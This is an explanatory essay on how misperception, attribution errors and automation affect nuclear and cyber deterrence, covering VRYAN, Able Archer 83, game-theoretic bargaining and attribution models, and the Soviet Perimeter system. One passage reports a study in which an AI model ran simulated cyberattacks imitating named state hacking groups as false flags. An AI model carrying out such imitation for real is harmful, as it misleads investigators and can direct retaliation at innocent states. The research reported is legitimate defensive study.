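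Reports produced under such orders are very weak evidence of a coming attack. Suppose an office sends an alarming report in 90% of the fortnights before an attack and in 80% of all other fortnights (invented figures). Each report is then only 1.125 times as likely before an attack as at other times, so ten independent reports should multiply the odds of an attack by just over 3. If Moscow believed that each report was twice as likely before an attack, it would multiply the odds by 1,024. Agreement between the reports and the computer's score would have been little reason to trust either more, because the same fear influenced both.

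### How close was war in November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after the false satellite alarm that Petrov dismissed, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new release procedures and simulated rising levels of alert. According to PFIAB, the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and used helicopters to take nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response.

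The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. A study published by the CIA (1997) also judged that the wider Soviet war scare, which began in 1981, was closer to fear than to propaganda.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, is the main sceptical account and draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the Able Archer exercise. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The claim that RYAN caused panic during the exercise rests mainly on the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and nobody has found the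 urgent telegram he remembered.

Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use, when frightened leaders would have been most watchful. This argument is less persuasive because, according to the Board, flights were suspended until the 10th.

RYAN may have been far from ready. Miles dates its final list of 292 warning signs to 1986. Markus Wolf (1984), the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* that the KGB had created a division to run the project only in July 1984, with 300 posts set aside across the organisation. He later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, concludes that it began in 1979 as a test of computers in intelligence analysis, started to become operational in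 1984 and perhaps never fully worked.

That is hard to reconcile with a model that had 200 staff and was producing monthly reports for the Politburo. The accounts may describe different parts of the project. One program could have been scoring long-term strength while another, meant to detect an imminent attack from hundreds of signs, was still in development. Or the Board's informants may have exaggerated. The KGB's archives remain closed, so nobody can settle this yet.

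The sceptics have the better case about November 1983. Soviet officials had reasons to deny panicking, but the archives support them on the most important point, that the Politburo was not considering a pre-emptive strike. The evidence that Soviet leaders feared growing American superiority is much stronger, and Miles accepts it. VRYAN is therefore a useful example of how software could mislead a government about its position, but there is no good evidence that it nearly caused a war.

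### The American estimates

American analysts had made a similar mistake without a computer. In two 1984 estimates, they wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the evidence could not support such confidence, whether or not the analysts were right. It recommended that analysts set out several explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it.

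As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there was a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was real, that ignoring a real fear would cause a loss of 100, and that toning down an exercise unnecessarily would cause a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 20 from ignoring the fear and 4 from toning down the exercise. Toning it down is the better policy even though the fear probably wasn't real, but a president who receives only the most likely explanation can't work this out.

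### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Governments that want to avoid war still care about the balance of strength because it affects what they can demand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon reasoned that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He asked why they sometimes fail to reach it.

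Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1, and A would win a war with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. The expected utility of war is p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B. If a settlement gives A a share x, then A accepts when

x ≥ p − a

and B accepts when 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − b, which is the same as

x ≤ p + b

Any share between p − a and p + b is at least as good as war for both. With costs of 0.1 to each side and a p of 0.5, that means any share from 0.4 to 0.6. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the bargaining examples below.)

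The two sides may estimate p differently. A will then accept no less than its own estimate minus 0.1, and B will offer no more than its own estimate plus 0.1. They cannot settle if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.2, the sum of their costs.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
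| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Yes |

If the true probability is 0.40, only A is wrong in the top row, yet no deal is possible. In the middle row, both states are wrong by the same amount but can still settle, although B gives away more territory than it needed to. The bottom row shows that even a large disagreement is harmless if each side is pessimistic about its own chances. The danger comes more from disagreement in which each side is too hopeful than from error itself.

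Errors about the cost of war also matter. If A's software estimated A's cost at 0.02 instead of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 between the two sides' estimates of the chance of winning would be enough to prevent a deal. If each side instead expected a cost of 0.5, no disagreement about the chance of winning could prevent one. Full nuclear war would be costlier still, so mutual optimism is most dangerous when both sides expect a limited war, which might then escalate.

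### When a shared forecast causes war

Another part of Fearon's argument fits VRYAN better. A state that expects to grow weaker cannot rely on a stronger opponent to honour today's settlement later, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are good, even if the two sides do not disagree about anything.

Suppose A and B divide the territory, worth 1 a year, in each of two years, and a war in the first year would settle the division for both. A has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but both states forecast only a 0.3 chance next year. If war does A damage worth 0.1, fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. Waiting is worth at most 1 this year, if B concedes everything, plus 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 next year, when B will concede as little as it can. The total is 1.2, so A attacks.

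If the forecast was wrong and A's chance next year would really have been 0.5, waiting could have been worth 1.4. Both sides shared the error that caused this war, so better agreement between them would not have prevented it. A falling VRYAN score could have led Soviet leaders to reason like A, especially as Soviet doctrine stressed the advantage of striking first. However, the enormous cost of nuclear war was a reason to wait. Even if war had a cost of only 0.5, fighting now would be worth 0.9 to A, while waiting could be worth 1.

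### The optimizer's curse

Mutual optimism often comes from pride, or from officers who tell leaders what they want to hear, but it can also arise from honest estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a decision analysis paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, explains that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is likely to be too high, because an error that inflates an option's estimate also makes the option more likely to be picked.

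Suppose a military staff compares ten war plans with peace, which has a value of 0. Every plan is truly worth −1, so peace is the right choice. The staff's estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the best-looking plan appears to be worth about +0.5 on average. There is an 82% chance that at least one plan looks better than peace.

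With a single plan, that chance would be only 16%. With 100 plans, at least one would almost certainly look better than peace, and the best would appear to be worth about +1.5. Software that generates and scores plans quickly can therefore make war look more attractive without being biased towards it. The inflated estimate would do more harm if the adviser gave heavy weight to the chance of victory, as the language models in *The Prompt War* did.

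Correlated errors weaken this effect. If one mistaken assumption raises or lowers all ten estimates equally, choosing the highest adds no further exaggeration, and the chance that any plan looks better than peace falls back to 16%. But in those cases all ten plans look better than peace, and the staff may mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose experience suggests that such plans have an average value of −1 and that their true values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, so by Bayes' rule its weight is

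0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

The prior gets the remaining weight of 0.8. A plan that appears to be worth +0.54 then has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.69, which is worse than peace. The prior is hard to estimate because few states have fought enough similar wars.

The curse can also prevent a settlement. Suppose A and B each test ten plans, each of which would actually give the side using it a 50% chance of winning, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, each side's best plan appears to give it about a 65% chance, so B puts A's chance at about 35%, 30 points below A's own estimate. If war would cost each side 10% of the value of what is in dispute, the gap is too wide for a deal about nine times in ten. If each side had tested only one plan, this would happen about 8% of the time.

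### Secret capabilities

Fearon argued that rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. They could in principle share their information before fighting, but each has secrets and a reason to bluff.

Suppose a secret weapon raises A's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.65. A knows this and B does not, so they are in the top row of the bargaining table. A's estimate is perfectly accurate, but they still don't reach a deal. Telling B about the weapon might help, but a weak state could make the same claim, and proving that the weapon exists might show B how to defeat it.

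Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, studied a capability of this kind, a cyberattack that may stop an enemy's nuclear launch. Two states in a confrontation each choose to stand firm or submit. If both stand firm, they launch, and nuclear war follows unless a cyberattack prevents it. A state does better by standing firm, whatever its opponent does, once its chance of disabling the opponent's launch exceeds

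(value of submitting − value of nuclear war) / [(value of submitting − value of nuclear war) + (value of winning − value of compromise)]

If avoiding nuclear war matters nine times as much as winning instead of compromising, the threshold is 9/10. Soper notes that nuclear war is so terrible that the real threshold is probably close to 1, so only an almost perfect cyberattack would change the game.

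When only one side has the capability to disable the other's nuclear launch and both know it, the vulnerable side submits and there is no nuclear exchange. If the capability is secret, the vulnerable state does not know whether its opponent has it. Suppose A has a 95% chance of disabling B's launch, and B cannot disable A's. B might stand firm, believing that A will back down, and then both try to launch. There is a 5% chance of a full nuclear exchange and a 95% chance that A's weapons hit B alone. The model treats that one-sided attack as no worse for B than submitting, which is hard to accept and makes secrecy look safer than it is.

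Rivals may find a state's AI capabilities especially hard to judge. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show how well a targeting model works or whether commanders trust it.

### Could better assessments bring estimates together?

Better software might reduce disagreement. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this case, arguing that writing on AI and escalation often neglects the calming effect of better information.

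The bargaining model supports the idea, within limits. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.5, and each side estimates it with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.15. A deal is impossible if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.2, and the chance of that is 17%. If better software cuts both standard deviations to 0.05, the chance falls to 0.2%. If only one side improves, it is still about 10%. Two enemies using the same flawed software on the same data would also agree, so their correlated errors would help them avoid war.

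But a more accurate estimate can widen the gap between the two sides' estimates if it draws on secrets. Suppose A is unsure whether its secret weapon works and puts its chance of winning at 0.50, against B's estimate of 0.40. They can still make a deal. If A then uses new software and correctly raises its estimate to 0.65, they no longer can.

CSIS studied a related question in two tabletop exercises in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups that received the same briefing, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. Over three rounds, Purple followed a script that escalated from a diplomatic crisis to limited strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks,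 including strikes on early-warning radars.

The groups showed no statistically significant difference in their strategies in the opening crisis or in their later ratings of nuclear risk. There were signs that they probed their rival differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group, which more often chose medium-strength responses. After the widespread attacks, the players who did not know about the AI hit back significantly harder with conventional weapons, which they described as escalating in order to de-escalate.

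CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but 29 players are too few to show that. With about 15 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly one standard deviation. Most or all of the players were probably American, and CSIS says that future games should include more people from other countries. The players had no AI adviser of their own. The experiment varied only what they knew about their rival's AI, so it did not test whether AI assessments make two sides' estimates converge. Its clearest result is about secrecy and is consistent with the worry that not knowing a rival's capabilities makes a conventional war more violent.

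The players who knew less recommended sending surveillance forces to find out how Purple was using AI, although some worried that this would undermine their efforts to calm the crisis. Players suggested that if Purple detected the extra surveillance, it would feel pressure to deploy military forces so as not to seem to be falling behind, which could lead to inadvertent escalation. CSIS therefore recommends that the United States and China discuss how automation affects escalation before a crisis begins. The talks could cover where each side uses AI and which systems would be most dangerous to attack. Neither side is likely to reveal how well its best systems work, so the talks would probably leave some of the most important disagreements about who would win unresolved.

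## A model of deterrence when the defender makes mistakes

Deterrence depends on the threat of punishment as well as on who would win a war. A defender that relies on faulty sensors or software will sometimes fail to punish an attacker and sometimes punish a state that did nothing. The simple rule that an attack is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds the expected punishment leaves out the second error, because it holds only if a state is safe as long as it does not attack.

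Suppose an attacker gains G by attacking and loses L if the defender punishes it. The defender punishes it with probability r after an attack, and with probability a when it has done nothing. On average, attacking is worth G − r × L and holding back is worth −a × L. Holding back is therefore the better choice only when

G < (r − a) × L

Suppose the loss from being punished, L, is 100 and the gain from attacking, G, is 30 (invented values). If the defender punishes 90% of attacks and never punishes an innocent state, attacking raises the expected loss by 90, which is more than the gain, so the threat works. If the defender punishes 60% of attacks but also has a 35% chance of punishing a state that did nothing, attacking raises the expected loss only from 35 to 60. That increase of 25 is less than the gain, so the threat fails, even though the expected loss after an attack is twice the gain.

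Missed attacks lower r, the probability that the defender retaliates after an attack, and false alarms raise a, the probability that it retaliates when there was no attack. A one-percentage-point drop in r weakens deterrence as much as a one-point rise in a. But after a false alarm, the defender also punishes a state that did nothing, and that state may hit back. Retaliating on weaker evidence raises both r and a, so it strengthens deterrence only if r rises more.

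### Several suspects

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky extended this reasoning to a defender with several possible attackers. They had cyberattacks in mind, where the culprit is often unclear.

In the model, at most one state at a time gets a chance to attack, and only that state knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. The signal may raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong state. The defender benefits from hitting the guilty state but loses on balance from hitting an innocent one.

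If retaliating gives the defender a benefit of y and hitting an innocent state does it a harm of 1, the defender should retaliate when its posterior probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. This is the action threshold from the strike-or-wait problem, with B = y and C = 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure of the suspect's guilt.

The attacker's condition generalizes (r − a) × L. For each possible signal, the attacker multiplies the chance of retaliation after that signal by how much an attack raises the signal's probability, then adds up the results. Here a covers only false alarms when nobody has attacked. A state may also face retaliation for someone else's attack, but it can't prevent that by not attacking, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. Misidentification weakens deterrence mainly by letting the guilty state escape retaliation.

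### Why one attacker makes the others bolder

The most important result is that when one state becomes more aggressive, the others do too, even if they have no contact with it. To see how, suppose an AI system attributes each drone strike to one of two states, A or B. It detects every strike, raises no false alarms, and identifies the right state 90% of the time. The victim retaliates when it is at least 80% sure who attacked. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

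| | Strikes by A | Strikes by B | Chance that a strike attributed to A is A's | Chance that a strike attributed to B is B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| A becomes more aggressive | 90 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| B takes advantage | 90 | 40 | 95% | 80% |

At first, the victim retaliates against whichever state the system identifies as the attacker. Then A launches 90 strikes instead of 10. The system wrongly attributes 9 of these to B and correctly attributes 9 of B's own 10, so an attribution to B is now right only half the time. The victim stops retaliating against B, although neither the system's accuracy nor B's behavior has changed.

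B used to face a 90% chance of punishment for each strike and now faces none, so it strikes more often. It can launch almost 40 strikes for every 90 of A's before the victim is again sure enough to retaliate. B's extra strikes also make attributions to A slightly less reliable. If the victim needed to be 97% sure before retaliating, A would now escape punishment as well.

This feedback does not go on forever, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every state doubled its attacks, none would look less guilty than before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing their own strategy.

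They conclude that a defender cannot plan deterrence one enemy at a time. They criticise the 2018 US cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China, since smaller attackers could hide behind those two and in turn give them cover. The mathematics supports this, but the paper does not measure the size of the effect in practice.

### Improvements that help and improvements that backfire

In the model, some improvements in detection and attribution always strengthen deterrence or leave it unchanged, while others can weaken it.

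| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it |
| More attacks detected, and the culprits of the new ones always identified correctly | Strengthens it |
| More attacks detected, with identification as accurate as before | Strengthens it |
| Attacks that the defender noticed but could not pin on the culprit now go unnoticed | Strengthens it |
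| More attacks detected, but the new ones are hard to attribute | Can weaken it |
| More certainty about attacks that already lead to retaliation | Can weaken it |

Reducing false alarms helps in two ways. It lowers a, and it makes each remaining alarm more convincing, so the defender retaliates more often after real attacks.

A case from 1998 illustrates the fourth row, which is the strangest. The Pentagon discovered break-ins to its computers that came through Abu Dhabi. It sent a strike team there because it suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues argue that if such mistakes make the United States reluctant to answer a real Iraqi attack, it would deter Iraq better by never noticing the teenagers. This argument considers only deterrence, and a defender that doesn't notice a break-in can't repair the damage.

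The paper shows how better detection can backfire with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates against a country when it is more than 75% sure that country attacked. At first, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half, and Iran misses a third of attacks by either country. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi only half the time and Israeli otherwise. An attack that looks Saudi is therefore certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is Israeli with a probability of 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

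Iran then starts detecting the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Only 38% of the attacks that look Saudi now come from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity, which cuts the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran stops retaliating for those too, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can.

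An AI system that searches network records for intrusions could cause the same problem if it had to name a culprit for every attack it found. Letting it answer "unknown" would avoid this. If Iran had put the newly detected attacks in a separate category, the attacks that looked Saudi would have remained convincing evidence of Saudi responsibility.

Extra certainty backfires in a different way. Suppose the United States detects 75% of North Korean attacks, has false alarms 25% of the time when there is no attack, and retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, which makes an alarm exactly 50% likely to be real. The United States then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks it detects. An alarm with the code is now certain to be real, but the absence of the code is evidence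 of innocence, so at the old rate of attack an alarm without it would be only 40% likely to be real, too low for retaliation. North Korea therefore attacks more, at a third of its opportunities, which brings the probability that an alarm without the code is real back up to 50%.

Both results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. If the United States could keep its discovery secret, the extra information could only help it.

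### Promising retaliation in advance

A defender that waits until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate will compare the benefit of punishing the culprit with the risk of hitting someone innocent. It will ignore deterrence, because retaliating can no longer prevent the attack. A defender that commits to a policy in advance can also consider how that policy affects the decision to attack. Baliga and colleagues show that the best commitment makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more.

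Another of their examples shows that the best commitment does not mean retaliating more after every signal. In this example, there is one possible attacker, which gets a chance to attack half the time.

| | No commitment | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after an ambiguous signal | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after a strong signal | 50% | 75% |
| When the attacker attacks | At every opportunity | Only when it has a lot to gain |

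The ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not there has been an attack, so retaliating after it raises r and a by the same amount and does not deter attacks. The defender does better by concentrating its threat of retaliation on the strong signal, which is three times as likely after an attack as without one. As attacks become rarer, the ambiguous signal is even more likely to be a false alarm.

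This is a good argument against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it. Automated retaliation would be an especially firm commitment, but it would also commit the defender to acting on the software's mistakes.

Baliga and colleagues also find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose the milder response. They see this as some support for the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against a devastating cyberattack. They acknowledge that the model doesn't account for some objections to such a policy, such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. The model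 also leaves out any counterattack, which seems a decisive omission when the retaliation is nuclear.

### False flags and AI attackers

An attacker can deliberately cause misidentification with a false-flag operation, which makes its attack look like someone else's. In a version of the model where one state can imitate others, that state prefers to imitate those that are aggressive, easy to imitate, easy to detect and easy to identify. Being easy to identify makes a state a better disguise because evidence against it is more convincing.

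According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. The case fits the theory, but it does not show that Russia would have held back if there had been no other obvious suspect.

A state with a bad reputation can also use the possibility of a false flag to deny its own attacks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts suspected the Chinese government of carrying out. But rogue Chinese civilians or another country could have been responsible.

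*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI could make cyberattacks easier to attribute by analysing more evidence, or harder by helping attackers imitate one another. To test imitation, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They then had it attack two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. In the ten runs on the simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques Claude used, depending on the group, appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating.

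Balassone and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, conclude that AI makes false flags "trivially accessible", but their evidence is too weak to support that. The groups' profiles overlap, so techniques that match one may match others too. In all 20 runs, the agents began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group they were imitating. They also left out custom malware and encrypted communications, which an investigator would look for. The experiment is better evidence that AI attackers will look alike, at least early in an attack, than that they can pass for a particular group. If they do look alike, evidence about technique will have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and will barely change the victim's prior, so the victim would blame whichever state it already suspected most.

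An AI attacker's behaviour can still help investigators identify the model it runs on. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that required an attacking agent to write short texts, such as a record of a software change, to get the passwords it wanted. From the agents' stated identities and writing habits, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The writing still gave useful clues when they told agents to hide their identity. But this method identifies the model, not the government or criminal using it. If two suspects are equally likely to use the same model, identifying it doesn't help investigators tell them apart.

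A drone attack in Kuwait on 26 November 2026 also left doubt about who had used the weapon. It killed two Italian technicians who worked for a unit of the German arms company Rheinmetall. Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran, which denied involvement, according to CNA's *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026) quoted a description of the drones as "Iranian-made". That is some evidence against Iran, but other forces also fly Iranian designs.

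Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a "false-flag" operation, according to Xinhua's *Iran describes deadly drone attack on Kuwait as "false-flag" operation* (2026). This allegation is unproven, and the model can't show whether it is true, because Iran's reputation makes it attractive to imitate and also makes its denials more useful. Iran's foreign minister offered a joint investigation with Kuwait and Italy, according to Free Press Journal's *'Precooked Recipe For War'* (2026). If investigators had real access, they could provide separate evidence, as the inspection of the Yinhe did in 1993.

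### Third parties who want a war

Most false flags are meant to avoid punishment, but a more dangerous kind is meant to make the victim punish someone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) discusses a third party that provokes a nuclear war between two other powers. During the Cold War, the main fear of this kind was that a small or new nuclear state would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

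Johnson thinks AI makes it more plausible that a third party could provoke a nuclear war, because the provocateur would not need a nuclear weapon. It could interfere with early-warning systems or spread false information in a crisis. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too. Israel said the report was fictitious, and the dispute went no further. The incident shows that a crude fake can fool a minister, but not that it could trigger a nuclear launch.

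Baliga and colleagues' model excludes provocateurs of this kind, because no attacker in it gains when the defender hits another state. The simple condition can include them. Let V be the provocateur's gain from a war between the other two, and m the amount by which its attack raises the probability of that war. It holds back only when

G + m × V < (r − a) × L

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that G is 0, V and L are both 100, r − a is 0.2 and m is 0.3. The provocateur expects to gain 30 and lose 20, so it attacks. If the defender promises harsher retaliation, r − a might rise to 0.3, but m might rise to 0.6, which would make the attack more attractive. A firm threat that deters someone who fears punishment can therefore encourage a provocateur who hopes to direct the punishment at someone else.

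### Do the assumptions hold?

The defender in the model knows how often its evidence is wrong, but a government with a new AI system might not. In the drone example, suppose A learns to imitate B, so that the system attributes 30% of A's strikes to B instead of 10%. If each state launches ten strikes, the system attributes 12 to B, and 9 of those, or 75%, are really B's. A victim that knows this will not retaliate against B, because it needs to be 80% sure. A victim that still trusts the old test results will be 90% sure and retaliate, and a quarter of the time B will not have launched the strike. Tests cannot establish the error rate permanently, because attackers can change their methods afterwards.

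Attackers also have to know what the defender can detect. Baliga and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the same effects would appear if attackers knew this only roughly. But an attacker that greatly underestimates r may attack when it should hold back, and one that underestimates a may hold back when attacking would benefit it. The defender could try to correct these beliefs, but it also has reasons to exaggerate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria the signals deter attacks, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

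The least realistic assumption for military use is that the game ends after the retaliation. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a popular article by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky in The National Interest, describes a hypothetical exchange in which a limited cyber-intrusion leads to retaliation, then to a Chinese attack on Washington's power grid that kills several people, and then to an American missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese coders. A fuller model would have to include each side's response to the other's last attack, and the possibility that the first retaliation hit the wrong country.

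Baliga and colleagues suggest such a model as future work. If B attacks A and A wrongly retaliates against C, then C may strike back at A, spreading the conflict. If C cannot tell who hit it, it may do nothing, so a second attribution failure could act as a "firewall" against escalation. That might work for secret cyberattacks, but is much less likely to work for an air or missile strike, because C will usually know who launched it.

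## Automated nuclear retaliation, from Perimeter to experiments on British MPs

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker much less if the attacker expects to kill everyone who could order the retaliation. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union prepared for such an attack with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a partly automated system for ordering a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead.

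### The design of Perimeter

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter would have worked. Once someone switched it on, it automatically monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was dead, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who, in this account, made the final decision.

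Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be running. The evidence includes interviews that Soviet insiders gave in the early 1990s. The last step in the system's operation is the least clear. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, the system would transfer authority to local commanders and also fire communication rockets to pass on the launch order. The machine in effect gave the order if the rockets launched automatically, but only determined who would decide if they waited for the official in the bunker.

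Perimeter could have made false alarms less dangerous. Leaders who expect retaliation even if they die have less reason to launch on warning, so their action threshold is higher. Any secure second-strike capability has the same effect.

But the system also created a new way to launch by mistake. While it was on, a mistaken launch required a false detection, a broken link and an official willing to fire. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false detection each year, the link is down 1% of the time, and the official fires in half of such cases. If these chances are independent, the risk is 1 in 200,000 a year. But a heavy conventional attack that hit a nuclear site could shake the ground, release radiation and cut the link together. If half of all false detections came with a broken link, the risk would be 1 in 4,000 a year, or 50 times as high. The official would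 also struggle to discover the mistake, because the broken link would cut off contact with the people best placed to correct it.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known only after Bruce Blair described it in 1993. The secrecy removed most of its value as a deterrent, because an attacker cannot take into account a system it doesn't know about.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

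Perimeter was designed to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when the victim has little left to lose. A nuclear threat over anything less is hard to believe, because a state that carried it out against another nuclear power would risk being destroyed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can create a risk that nuclear war will break out without a deliberate decision, so it does not have to convince its opponent that it would choose war.

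In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers on one rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely whatever either of them intends. The game of chicken illustrates a different tactic. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, which leaves the decision to the other driver.

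Automated nuclear launch combines both tactics. It raises the risk of nuclear war for both sides, because the system might launch by mistake. It also commits its owner to the threat, because the program would carry it out even if the owner had changed its mind. Delegating launch authority to officers or putting missiles on high alert also raises the risk, but a person still has to choose to launch.

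The size of the necessary risk depends on the stakes. Let S be the target's loss from giving in, W its loss from a nuclear war, and q the extra risk of war from holding out. The target should give in when

q × W > S, or q > S / W

With invented values of 10 for S and 1,000 for W, the target should give in if the risk of war is above 1%. It will hold out if it sees only a 0.1% chance of a deliberate launch, but it should give in if an unreliable launch system raises the risk to 2%. The threatening state runs that risk too. If it would gain 10 from winning and lose 1,000 in a war, the threat is worth making only if the target is more than two-thirds likely to give in.

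The risk must also fall when the target gives in, as it does when the climber steps back from the edge. If the launch system stays on and is just as likely to malfunction afterwards, giving in makes the target no safer. This follows from the deterrence condition, in which only the difference between the risks of attacking and holding back affects the choice.

### The case for an American dead hand

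In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried about hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, which leave less time to respond. A first strike might destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation, or rush the president into a bad decision. If retaliation were automatic, an attacker would gain much less by striking the leadership first.

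A country could in principle be unable to retaliate even if its weapons survive, because a second strike also needs an order that reaches them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that enough weapons survive but only a 50% chance that the order gets through (invented figures). If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation is 45%, and making the weapons certain to survive would raise it only to 50%.

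The main objection is that the system could launch by mistake, causing deaths that could not be undone. A fully automatic system would have nobody to reject a false warning, as Petrov did. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites failures of automated systems elsewhere. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which temporarily wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes.

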